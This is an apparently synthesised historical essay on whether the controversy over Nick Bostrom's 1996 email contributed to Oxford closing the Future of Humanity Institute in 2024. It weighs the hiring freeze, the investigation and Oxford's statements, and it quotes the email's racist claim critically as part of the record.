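# Did the 2023 controversy over Nick Bostrom's email contribute to the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute?

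## The institute, its faculty and the freeze of 2020

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-run prospects and the catastrophes that might cut them short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. Fifteen months before the closure, Bostrom publicly apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, and Oxford then suspended and investigated him. But FHI was in serious trouble well before the email surfaced, and its former staff trace its end to a long conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty), which housed the institute and administered its money and contracts.

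The main dates are these:

- 2005: Bostrom founds FHI.
- 2020: restrictions on FHI's hiring and fundraising begin (the freeze).
- January 2023: Bostrom publishes the apology, and Oxford's investigation follows.
- August 2023: the investigation ends in Bostrom's favour.
- Late 2023: the Faculty announces that it will not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.
- April 2024: FHI closes.

The freeze, the non-renewal and the closure were separate decisions. The email could have influenced one but not another, so each needs its own evidence. The freeze grew out of FHI's odd position in the university.

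### Origins, money and growth

FHI began with a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford in 2005. The money paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. Bostrom was already a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty, and heard of Martin's plans through another young philosopher, Julian Savulescu. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history for the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Tom Ough treats Bostrom's position in the Faculty as the stroke of luck that made the institute possible. FHI fit reasonably well in the Faculty at first, since its early work was largely on the ethics of human enhancement and it shared offices with Oxford's centre for practical ethics.

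The institute's research then moved beyond philosophy, but the institute stayed in the Faculty of Philosophy. By the 2010s its main subjects were existential risk (the danger that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential) and artificial intelligence, and it later added biological threats. It recruited computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, and by Ough's account it eventually employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, recalls that senior hires whose home discipline lay outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange".

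The problem grew as FHI's funding grew. Until 2016 Martin's school at Oxford supplied about 60% of the institute's funding, while the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied about 20% each. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, brought in larger sums. The most important new funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism. FHI staff had helped to found that movement, which tries to do the most good with given resources. Open Philanthropy granted FHI £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. Sandberg notes that the donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest in the Faculty's history at the time.

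FHI never spent a large part of it. Sandberg attributes this to the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and its later hiring freezes. The limited capacity could have slowed hiring without ill will on anyone's part. FHI had grown from three salaried researchers and a director to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. It started an AI governance programme in 2017 and, in 2018, a Research Scholars Programme that took on promising young researchers for two years. FHI also preferred short contracts, because dismissing people at Oxford was nearly impossible, and it offered extensions to perhaps 30% of those it hired. All of this created administrative work, much of it for the Faculty's own office.

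Staff joked about that office by defining a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the effort of reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant released into FHI's account within the Faculty after both the funder and the university had approved it. Carrick Flynn, the administrator who handled the grant, confirmed the number in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion under Pablo's (2024) post *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which linked to the final report. The anecdote is good evidence of dysfunction, but it does not show who was responsible or how typical the case was.

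The Faculty and FHI also had different priorities. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom complained of a hiring culture in which the Faculty would replace a teacher of ancient philosophy who retired after 40 years with another one, while FHI wanted to change direction as its questions changed. FHI's philosophy may also have made the delays harder to bear, since Bostrom had argued in an earlier paper that any delay in reaching a flourishing future wastes value on an astronomical scale.

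Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened in 2018, when a new faculty chair, Chris Timpson, arrived. This is one side's account, and Timpson declined to comment. The timing is also weak evidence that his arrival was the cause, because FHI received its largest grant and started its scholars programme in 2018, so the Faculty's administrators would have had more work that year under any chair.

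### What the freeze did

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) describes a freeze on fundraising and hiring that began in 2020. Ough dates it to late 2020 and adds that it came as a shock. FHI could not take on new staff or research scholars, except when it occasionally negotiated an exemption. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the measures were meant to throttle the institute's work.

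The hiring freeze probably did more damage than the fundraising freeze. FHI still had millions of pounds from Open Philanthropy, so it could have gone some years without raising more. But it could not replace people who left, and people on short contracts leave often. The fundraising freeze was stranger, since universities seldom turn money away. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting under Pablo's post, said it sounded "extremely unusual" and hoped the reasons would come out.

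FHI's largest loss came in 2021, when the AI governance team, which had grown into its biggest, left the university and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that the team left to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. Other lead researchers and most of the younger ones also left. Tanya Singh, who had run much of the institute's operations and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. By then headcount had fallen back to its level when Singh arrived in 2017. The Faculty seconded a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours.

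The restrictions on money and staff also combined to stop a forecasting project from expanding. The researcher Jan Kulveit had led the project during the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers.

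Sandberg and the closing statement both attribute the freeze to the Faculty, while Ough attributes it to the university. These accounts may not conflict, since the Faculty is part of the university and Ough, as a journalist, may have used the larger name loosely. The difference would matter if the order came from above the Faculty, because the Faculty would then have been carrying out someone else's policy. Sandberg was there and Ough was not, which makes the Faculty the more likely source, but neither cites a document or names whoever made the decision.

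### Was it the pandemic?

Oxford froze recruitment across the whole university in 2020. The vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, announced the freeze in an email to staff that April, as BBC News reported in *Coronavirus* (2020), and it was to last for an initial 12 months. FHI might have been unable to hire that year because nobody at Oxford could, but this innocent explanation needs checking.

The rules do not support this. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020), in force from 21 April, applied the freeze to posts that the university paid for itself. Departments could still fill research posts below the most senior grade if external grants paid for them in full. According to a summary table in the same document, administrative posts needed approval from the division or a central panel even when outside money paid for them. The most senior research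 and administrative appointments went to a central panel regardless of funding.

So the general freeze could have made FHI slower to replace an administrator or appoint a very senior researcher, but it should not have stopped FHI from hiring an ordinary researcher with Open Philanthropy's money. The protocol covered only recruitment, so it cannot explain the ban on fundraising either.

The timing also fits badly. By November 2020, around when Ough says FHI's freeze began, Oxford had put its academic divisions in charge of running the protocol. In the division for mathematics, physics and the life sciences, the University of Oxford's *Recruitment Protocol in MPLS* now exempted posts with 80% outside funding. The Faculty belongs to a different division, Humanities, where faculties need no divisional approval for externally funded research posts, according to the University of Oxford's undated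 *Academic Appointments* guidance.

The exemption of April 2020 was for posts paid from "external grants", and Sandberg calls the 2018 money both a grant and a donation. If Oxford's accountants classed it as a donation, the exemption might not have covered FHI's posts. Even so, a temporary recruitment rule would not explain restrictions that still hampered FHI in 2022. The pandemic may have been the occasion for the freeze, or caused some of the early delay, but the freeze that FHI's staff describe looks like a decision about FHI in particular.

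### FHI's own part in the breakdown

The Faculty's reasons for that decision are much harder to establish, because it appears never to have published them. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the short general statement it had issued when FHI closed. Almost everything known about the quarrel therefore comes from people who worked at FHI or sympathised with it, and Asterisk receives funding from Open Philanthropy. Sandberg warns readers that the final report is neither unbiased nor complete. The record is still usable because a fair amount of it goes against FHI's interest.

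Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the most useful witness because he was an administrator at FHI and dealt with the Faculty for four years. He then left to run a sister institute at Cambridge that he had helped to start in 2012. According to him, FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Under Pablo's post he wrote that the breakdown was not one-sided, and that he had managed to repair some of the key relationships for a time. He expected that Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the Faculty was the largest single cause of the outcome. He was extrapolating, because he had left before the freeze, but he saw the earlier period at first hand and dates the trouble to well before the new chair of 2018. Flynn took the opposite view in the same discussion, writing that "FHI died because Oxford killed it."

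The offences Ough collected are small. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying the monthly charges. None of this would justify freezing an institute, but a few years of it might well convince a faculty office that FHI did not think the rules applied to it. Bostrom was ill-suited to repairing the damage. By all accounts he spent little time on relations with the Faculty, and he guarded his research time so closely that Singh remembered knocking on his office door only seven or eight times in five years.

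FHI's attempt to bypass the Faculty seems to have made matters worse. The institute asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to argue to the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford received this badly. That reaction is understandable, since a donor was in effect asking the university to overrule one of its own faculties.

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of FHI's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and harmed the institute by putting research ahead of its relationship with the university. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the Faculty. Bostrom called it well-meaning but "a bit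 of a facepalm", and said that it "set us back administratively by about a year". The letter came too late to have caused the freeze, but it may have helped to prolong it by giving the Faculty a senior insider's confirmation of its complaints.

Sandberg concedes much of this in the final report. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to keep a stable relationship with the Faculty, and that it several times made serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message. He also thinks that FHI kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions carry more weight than they would from a critic, because Sandberg was a loyal colleague writing to honour the institute.

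The Faculty housed another young institute with similar interests, the Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good. Ough describes it as less zany and more academically legible than FHI. It ran from 2018 to 2025, according to its *History of GPI*, and closed about a year after FHI. Its survival through the freeze suggests that the Faculty could tolerate the subject matter, and that FHI's way of working was a larger part of the problem.

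FHI's staff had seen the danger coming by 2019, when they held a brainstorming session on existential risks to FHI itself. Ough (2025) describes the session in a footnote to *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book that retells the institute's history. Staff put suggestions into a shared document and voted on them. An FHI veteran told Ough that many people proposed some version of "administrative headwinds", including "the hiring freeze".

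That detail is hard to explain, because Sandberg, the closing statement and Ough's own narrative all date the start of the freeze to 2020. The veteran may have mistakenly placed later events in an earlier document, staff may have listed a freeze as something they feared, or there may have been an earlier restriction that the published accounts omit. Slight evidence favours the last explanation. Sandberg writes of "hiring freezes" in the plural, and Bostrom told Ough of new rules and "dictated limitations" in "2019 or 2020". If the veteran's account is even roughly right, people at FHI were naming the university's administration as a threat to the institute's survival at least three years before the 1996 email became public.

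## The email, the apology and Oxford's investigation

Bostrom sent the email to the Extropians list, a 1990s mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. In August 1996, when Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics, members of the list were discussing whether offending people is useful. David Musick (1996), in *Offending People's Minds*, had argued that blunt statements, unlike insults, can provoke people into thinking for themselves.

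Bostrom shared the taste for bluntness but doubted that it worked on outsiders. In *Re: Offending People's Minds* (1996) he wrote that the more repugnant a statement was, the more it appealed to him, provided it was logically correct. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", a sentence he said he liked and thought true. From what he had read, he thought Black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, but he said he might be wrong about the facts. He denied disliking Black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly. He wrote that most people would hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred, which he spelled out using a racial slur.

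In his email, Bostrom used the slur to illustrate what he did not mean, but he asserted the claim about intelligence as his own view. He offered no cause for the difference he alleged and did not mention genes or eugenics. Much of the argument in 2023 was about whether he had apologised for both the slur and the claim.

### How the email surfaced

Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had become a fierce critic of the movement, came across the email in 2022. Torres was working on a series of articles about longtermism and eugenics, beginning with Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023). To check that the email was real, Torres wrote to everyone in the thread, and one of them confirmed it. Torres also asked Sandberg, an old acquaintance, who replied that it was probably authentic and then, Torres believes, warned Bostrom. Before Torres could publish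 the email, Bostrom posted it on his own website with an apology dated 9 January 2023.

Bostrom does not use Twitter, so Sandberg posted the link there for him. The post almost certainly went up on 11 January, although Ough dates it to 9 January. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (Habiba Banu, 2023) dates the apology to the 9th and Sandberg's thread to the 11th. Banu was writing within days of both, whereas Ough wrote more than a year later and may have taken the date from the apology. The later date also fits the first institutional statements, which followed on 12 and 13 January.

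### What Bostrom apologised for

Bostrom began *Apology for an Old Email* by explaining why he was publishing it. He had heard that somebody was digging through the list's archives, and he wanted to get ahead of any "smear campaigns". He described the list as unmoderated and noisy, and thought it would probably have been best if everyone had forgotten what was on it. He then reproduced the email with the slur intact.

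Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and the slur "repulsive", and apologised "unreservedly". He wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views, "then or now", and that he had apologised for it within 24 hours in 1996.

The list's archive makes part of this hard to accept. On 26 August 1996, at least two days after the email, Bostrom (1996) was still defending provocative words, because he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language". On 30 August he was still explaining the sentence. In a message that Eric Watt Forste (1996) quoted, Bostrom suggested that his reader might have taken it to be about all Black people. Forste replied that anyone who insists on phrasings they know are easily misunderstood will get trouble.

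Bostrom may well have apologised for the slur within a day and kept defending the sentence, in which case his account and the archive are both right. But he neither quoted nor linked to the 1996 apology, so readers could not see what it covered. He was also still explaining the sentence a week later, so he had not disowned it. That is hard to reconcile with his assurance that the email misrepresented his views even when he wrote it, unless he meant only the hatred that the slur conveyed.

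Bostrom next set out his "actual views". He thought it deeply unfair that some people lack education, nutrition and basic healthcare, and that this produces unequal lives and sometimes differences in cognitive capacity. He listed charities he had supported, including the Black Health Alliance. He took no position on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He said the question was outside his expertise and did not particularly interest him, and that he would leave the debate to people who knew more.

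He then asked whether he supported eugenics, and answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He mentioned the atrocities committed in its name, but noted that bioethicists sometimes use the word more broadly, to cover genetic screening for parents who undergo IVF. He favoured wide parental choice in such matters, including for some enhancements as well as treatments. He cited several of his own papers on the subject, then apologised again.

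### Objections and defences

Many critics thought the apology was evasive about the claim that mattered most, the one about IQ. The Daily Beast, in *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* (2023), pointed out that Bostrom had not explicitly apologised for it. He had repudiated the whole email, which on its face includes the claim, but he never wrote that the claim was false. In a forum discussion of *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, one commenter could not tell what had changed in Bostrom's opinions, or whether he thought the email was wrong or just bad publicity. Banu called the apology defensive and thought it showed little grasp of the harm done by ideas about racial superiority, citing the roughly 60,000 sterilisations under US eugenics programmes.

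The passage's vagueness allowed hostile readings. The Oxford Blue's *Investigation launched into Oxford don's racist email* reported that Bostrom had claimed there might be a disparity in cognitive capacity between white and Black people, although he had named no groups in that passage.

Torres found it hard to avoid the conclusion that Bostrom still believed what he had written in 1996, and cited his later work as evidence. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential risk, meaning that less intellectually talented people might have more children than the talented until the species grew less intelligent. Vice, in *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, made the same connection but also reported Bostrom's caveats that the trend might not hold and that genetic engineering might counteract it. The passage Torres quoted does not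 mention race. Torres inferred a racial meaning from the birth rates of the time and from a 2017 chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg that cites, among other papers, one reporting racial differences in test scores. Torres also quoted a paper in which Bostrom called racism unacceptable, but discounted the statement. Bostrom's later work shows a lasting interest in heredity and intelligence, but it is fairly weak evidence that he still believed what he wrote in 1996.

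Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator and by then acting director of its sister institute at Cambridge, had publicly said he was "profoundly disappointed" that Bostrom's apology did not clearly disavow race science. But in a comment on *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, an anonymous forum post of March 2023, he wrote that he had never heard racist views in his years at FHI and would have left if he had.

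Other critics asked why Bostrom discussed genetics and eugenics in the apology at all. The blogger titotal (2023), in *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*, argued that readers should judge an apology by how well it apologises, regardless of whether its science is accurate, and considered this one of the worst he had seen. Torres's explanation for the digression is that Bostrom knew what the coming articles were about. If so, he was answering an accusation that almost none of his readers had yet seen, which would explain why they were puzzled.

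Bostrom's defenders admired the passage that his critics disliked. A Black Nigerian commenter living in Britain wrote under Banu's post that the affair had slightly improved their opinion of Bostrom, because he had not pretended to hold more acceptable views. Another reader replied that such talk probably hurt other Black people in effective altruism and made the movement's work harder, and asked whether one man's sense of integrity was worth that. The commenter's defence is a good answer to anyone who wanted Bostrom to feign certainty about genetics, but it does not explain why he left people guessing about the claim he had stated without hesitation in 1996.

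Sandberg wrote that the email did not reflect the man he had known for 25 years. He also suggested that the email had become more offensive as attitudes changed. The replies on the list count against that suggestion, because two members objected on 23 August 1996. (The archive dates the email to the 24th, presumably because a clock was wrong.) Sarah Marr (1996) saw a contradiction in claiming to be objective while setting out to cause repugnance. Fred Moulton (1996) objected to offering the sentence as an example of a "truth", and suggested that people looking for offensive truths might look for some about themselves.

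The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a leading organisation in the movement, shared an office building with FHI. On 12 January Shakeel Hashim (2023) posted its *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*, which condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and the callous discussion of ideas that can harm Black people. Many forum users attacked the one-paragraph statement as public relations. One of CEA's leaders later said in the Centre for Effective Altruism thread that staff had drafted it as a quotation for journalists and that posting it on the forum was a mistake. The business empire of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist, had collapsed a few months earlier. The movement was still recovering, so its organisations had reason to react fast.

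### Oxford condemns, investigates and suspends

Oxford also condemned Bostrom's views within days, while its investigation was still open. A spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the university and the Faculty were investigating but condemned the views "in the strongest terms possible". On 13 January the Faculty issued its own statement, which the student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*. The Faculty affirmed its commitment to free speech but added that it had "no room for hate speech". Its board rejected the language of the email and the views that had come to light in "a faculty member's historic email and their recent apology". The board's chair sent the same words to every philosophy student.

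The board thus rejected views in the apology as well as in the email, without specifying which ones. The Faculty was helping to investigate Bostrom, and it had already taken a public position on the apology, whose sincerity was in question. This didn't necessarily make the inquiry unfair, since a person can sincerely hold a view that others reject. But the Faculty's displeasure in January 2023 was partly about something Bostrom had written that month, as the director of an institute with which it was already on bad terms.

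Students wanted the university to do more. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black student who took philosophy as part of a classics degree, told Cherwell that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. Bostrom's dismissal was a real possibility. The anonymous March post cited the case of Noah Carl, a junior researcher whom a Cambridge college dismissed in 2019 after an investigation into his work on race and intelligence.

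According to Ough, the university suspended Bostrom during the inquiry and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do anything connected with FHI. It is not clear when the suspension began. Ough gives no date, Oxford's statements to the press in January mention only an investigation, and the March post refers to Bostrom as the sitting director. Oxford may have kept the suspension quiet, or imposed it some time after the scandal broke. If it ran from January, it lasted about seven months.

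FHI was badly placed to do without him. The freeze had shrunk it, Singh had left, and, according to the March post, its website listed nobody as research support. Staff told Ough that when they asked the university for clarity, it refused to speak to them, saying that FHI's affairs were a matter for the director. But the university had barred Bostrom, the director, from talking to them. A former colleague described him as "an extreme stickler for rules", so he probably obeyed the ban.

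Oxford has not given its side of this. A university might reasonably insist on dealing with an institute through its head, but it could also have appointed an acting head, and Ough mentions none. The most concrete harm the affair did to FHI was that for months its senior staff, who were looking for a way to save the institute, could neither consult the person who ran it nor get an answer from the university.

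FHI also seems to have lost a researcher over the affair. Jonas Sandbrink, the last full-time member of its biosecurity group, resigned in early 2023 and complained of the director's "careless attitude" to "social justice and basic human decency". The complaint sounds like a response to the apology, though a former colleague's comment under the March post indicates that Sandbrink was also unhappy about mentorship. The post's author expected the apology to strain FHI's relations with its funders too, but offered little evidence beyond some tweets about the need for care with such subjects by Dustin Moskovitz, one of the main funders of Open Philanthropy. The author also predicted that the freeze would last as long as Bostrom remained director.

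### The outcome

Oxford gave Bostrom its decision on 10 August 2023. It told him, "We do not consider you to be a racist," and said it did not think he held racist views and considered his apology sincere. It also mentioned the distress his actions had caused, and said it was "encouraged" that he had begun to reflect on them and educate himself.

These words are public because Bostrom added them to the end of the apology on his website. They are an excerpt, with an ellipsis in the middle, and Oxford appears never to have published the decision, in full or in summary. Ough attributes the words to "a representative of the university", but he quotes only a sentence that also appears on Bostrom's site, so he may not be an independent source. There is little reason to doubt the quotation, since Bostrom returned to his official duties and Oxford could easily have objected to a misquotation.

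The omission is more of a problem. A decision of this kind might well include a finding about Bostrom's conduct, a warning or conditions for his return, and the remark about self-education would fit any of these. The excerpt does show that Oxford cleared him on both his beliefs and his sincerity. It contains nothing about whether he should keep directing FHI, whether the institute had a future in the Faculty, or whether the Faculty would lift the freeze.

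## How the institute was closed

Bostrom returned to his duties in August 2023. Before the end of the year, the Faculty had decided not to renew the contracts of everyone left at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Nobody has published the month of that decision or the reasons for it. FHI wrote in its closing statement that the Faculty "decided" this, whereas Sandberg wrote that the Faculty "announced" it. The difference may mean nothing, but the Faculty could have announced a decision made by someone above it. The two accounts are otherwise worded so similarly that they are probably not independent.

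The non-renewal was enough to close FHI because its staff worked on temporary contracts. Sandberg wrote in his personal reflections, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". The Faculty did not have to dismiss anyone mid-contract, or even say that FHI was closing. Bostrom told Ough that he had expected this: "I'd imagined the faculty would, as it were, let us bleed out."

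The decision came within five months of the end of the investigation, so the two may be connected. The Faculty may have put off any decision about FHI until it knew whether the director would stay, in which case the investigation affected the date of the decision more than the result. It may also have been waiting for contracts that were about to expire anyway. The contracts' end dates would help settle this, but they are not public.

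### The rescue plans

FHI's senior staff had been trying to save the institute for some time, and Ough describes four plans.

The least disruptive option was to split Bostrom's job, leaving him in control of the research and giving the management to a chief executive. This would have dealt with much of what Cotton-Barratt complained about in his 2021 resignation letter. Ough does not explain why it never happened. The plan had obvious weaknesses, since FHI would have needed permission to appoint an outsider during a hiring freeze, and the new chief executive would still have depended on the Faculty for money and contracts.

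Staff also considered moving FHI into one of Oxford's colleges, which are self-governing and employ their own people. FHI could then have left the Faculty and kept the Oxford name. Ough does not explain this plan's failure either, or say whether staff ever approached a particular college.

FHI could have left Oxford, as the AI governance team did in 2021, but staff valued their association with the university and were reluctant to give it up. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. Money may have become an obstacle too. In the summer of 2022, FHI staff were among the many people travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to longtermist projects. His business collapsed that autumn, so an independent FHI would have had one fewer rich donor. FHI still had a large unspent grant from Open Philanthropy, but the university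 held that money.

The fourth plan, a transfer to the Faculty of Physics, got as far as discussions. It made some sense because most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers, and physics belongs to a different academic division with its own hiring rules. Ough reports that FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer, but gives no evidence for this. The physicists may instead have had second thoughts about taking on an institute with FHI's reputation. If the staff were right, though, Oxford's later explanation for the closure is less credible, because a faculty that lacked the capacity to run FHI should have been glad to see another part of the university take it.

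Ough does not say whether these plans failed before, during or after Bostrom's suspension, only that staff pursued them "throughout this era". Ough mentions them after describing the suspension and its outcome. Staff could hardly have settled the plan for a chief executive during the suspension, because it needed Bostrom's agreement and he was forbidden to speak to his colleagues. The same goes for a transfer to physics, which would normally involve the institute's director.

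If staff were negotiating in the first half of 2023, the email could also have hurt their chances because a college or faculty would have had to consider adopting an institute whose director was under investigation for racism. One former member of FHI told Ough that the controversy, including the argument over the apology, had further damaged its reputation. The email could therefore plausibly have contributed to FHI's closure without influencing the Faculty. But nobody involved has said that a potential host withdrew because of it, and Bankman-Fried's fraud had also embarrassed FHI a few months earlier.

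### March and April 2024

Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, remembered this period as a "weird limbo". It ended for him in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and told him that FHI was closing and that he would need to return his computer. Hammond told Ough that he was not surprised to hear it from the IT worker, because it seemed typical of how the university was communicating by then.

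It is a little odd that the closure was news to Hammond, since the Faculty had announced the non-renewal months earlier. Perhaps the announcement had not reached everyone. Or perhaps staff had expected to work until their own contracts expired, as Bostrom's remark about bleeding out suggests, and learned only in March that the institute would end for all of them at once. The non-renewal had already made FHI's end very likely, and if the second explanation is right, the closure changed when and how it happened.

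Sandberg deposited his final report in Oxford's research archive on 12 April. It describes the closure of 16 April in the past tense, so staff had at least a few days' notice of the final date. Hammond and his colleagues left their office in Trajan House, and the university told the building's other occupants not to use the empty room.

Bostrom was working on a book in an Alpine chalet when the institute closed. Two days later, *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (Daily Nous, 2024) reported that he would be leaving Oxford. He seems to have gone willingly. He later called the end a relief, and he told Ough, "I feel I've had my fill of academia," describing himself as a free man who was in no hurry to put the chains back on.

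The philosopher Toby Ord, one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, took the remaining staff and some friends to an Oxford pub for what they now call the wake. In his eulogy he said that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to bring it about. Ord then posted the closing statement on FHI's website.

### Oxford's public statements

In that statement, FHI attributed the freeze and the non-renewal to the Faculty, but it did not say who was responsible for the closure itself, and neither did Sandberg. Oxford took responsibility as a university. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the student newspaper Cherwell reported a spokesperson's statement that Oxford had taken the "difficult decision" to close FHI, which it described as a research centre in the Faculty. The spokesperson thanked the research team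 and gave no reason for the closure.

Oxford gave the Oxford Times a different statement, which Ough also received. The university said it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" as part of its governance processes, and that after such consideration "the decision was made" to close FHI. It added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work.

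In its second, longer statement, Oxford still did not say what was wrong with FHI's structure, which body had considered the matter or what alternatives had been looked at. Nor did it mention Bostrom, the email, money or the quality of FHI's research. The reference to governance processes suggests that somebody above the Faculty at least approved the closure. But a university's press office routinely speaks for its faculties, so the wording is weak evidence about who first proposed closing FHI. The Oxford Times itself reported that the Faculty had shut FHI down.

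Most likely, the Faculty decided to end FHI in late 2023 and the university then approved or carried out the formal closure. If so, both sides' accounts are true, and the people who explained the closure to the press or to Bostrom may not have known the Faculty's reasons.

### What Oxford told Bostrom

Oxford gave Bostrom a more specific reason in private. He told Ough that the university said it did not have the operational capacity to manage FHI. He also asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university said it had not.

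These two answers are the most direct evidence on the question, and Bostrom is the source for both. Ough does not report who gave them, when, or whether they were in writing. He adds that Oxford has not contradicted the account, but Oxford has not confirmed it either. It answered all of Ough's detailed questions with its general statement. According to Ough, Bostrom asked about the decision to close FHI, so the answer may not have covered the Faculty's earlier decision about the contracts.

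The capacity explanation has some merit. Even Sandberg blames the Faculty's limited capacity for some of the delay in spending the 2018 grant. In his personal reflections, he gives an explanation similar to Oxford's but less flattering, writing that FHI closed because "it did not fit in with the surrounding administrative culture". He compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had grown too big for its hole.

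But FHI was already back to its 2017 size by the summer of 2022, and it continued to lose staff after that. By 2024, the burden on the Faculty should have been lighter than at any time since the large grants arrived. FHI had also once had capable administrators of its own, and the freeze made it hard to replace them when they left. If Oxford lacked the capacity to manage FHI in 2024, that was partly because of what it had done since 2020. The explanation may accurately describe the final months, but it doesn't explain why the Faculty let things get to that point.

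Oxford appears to have said nothing more about its reasons since then, and no freedom-of-information request seems to have produced internal papers on the closure.

### What Oxford did next

Within five months, Oxford announced a new centre for philosophy and AI in the same faculty. In its announcement, *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab*, the university promised "a vibrant community for big-picture thinking" about a future in which AI helps people flourish. The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, funded the lab and endowed a professorship for its director, Philipp Koralus.

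Ough thinks the new lab sounded much like FHI with different staff and more respect for classical philosophy, and he assumes Oxford designed it as a replacement. He dates the announcement to within four months of the closure. It was slightly later, since the earliest coverage of the launch on the HAI Lab's press page is from 4 September 2024, about four and a half months after FHI closed.

The lab resembles FHI mostly in its publicity, since its purpose is to turn philosophical ideas such as reason, autonomy and decentralisation into open-source software. Koralus studies human reasoning and was already a member of the Faculty. The same press page includes an August 2023 article about his work on AI, so that work also predates the closure. A donor and a university usually need more than a few months to agree on an endowed chair, so Oxford was probably talking to the Cosmos Institute while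 FHI still existed. That timing is equally consistent with a plan to replace FHI and with two unrelated decisions.

The lab doesn't quite refute the claim that Oxford lacked capacity, because Oxford put it inside the Institute for Ethics in AI, which presumably already had administrators. According to Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024), that institute is part of the Faculty and dates from 2020. So the Faculty took on one institute concerned with AI in the same year that it froze another. Evidently it did not object to AI as a subject, to private donors or to working with technologists, so its objection was to something more particular about FHI, perhaps its administration, its research, its director or some mixture of these.

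Oxford has continued to expand its work on AI. When it announced in November 2025 that Nigel Shadbolt would chair its AI research, the University of Oxford (2025) described an AI governance initiative that draws on philosophy, law, public policy and computer science. FHI's largest team had worked on AI governance. The Human-Centered AI Lab was still active in mid-2026, when the Institute for Ethics in AI reported on a lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave for the lab.

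Oxford turned the centre for practical ethics that once shared offices with FHI into a new Uehiro Oxford Institute. In *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*, the university thanked the institute's outgoing head for managing the change over the previous three years. This gives some support to Oxford's claim that it routinely reviews its research structures, and it shows that a review could end in reorganisation instead of closure.

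The Global Priorities Institute, which had a better relationship with the Faculty, closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its published history. It had no scandal comparable to Bostrom's email. Its closure makes it somewhat more plausible that FHI would have closed without the email controversy, although an institute can also close because its funding ends or its leaders leave.

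## The dispute over the cause

People who worked at FHI mostly blame bureaucracy for its closure, while many journalists and critics discussed the closure alongside the 1996 email. Almost nobody has said outright that the email caused the closure, so these accounts conflict less than they seem to.

### The insiders

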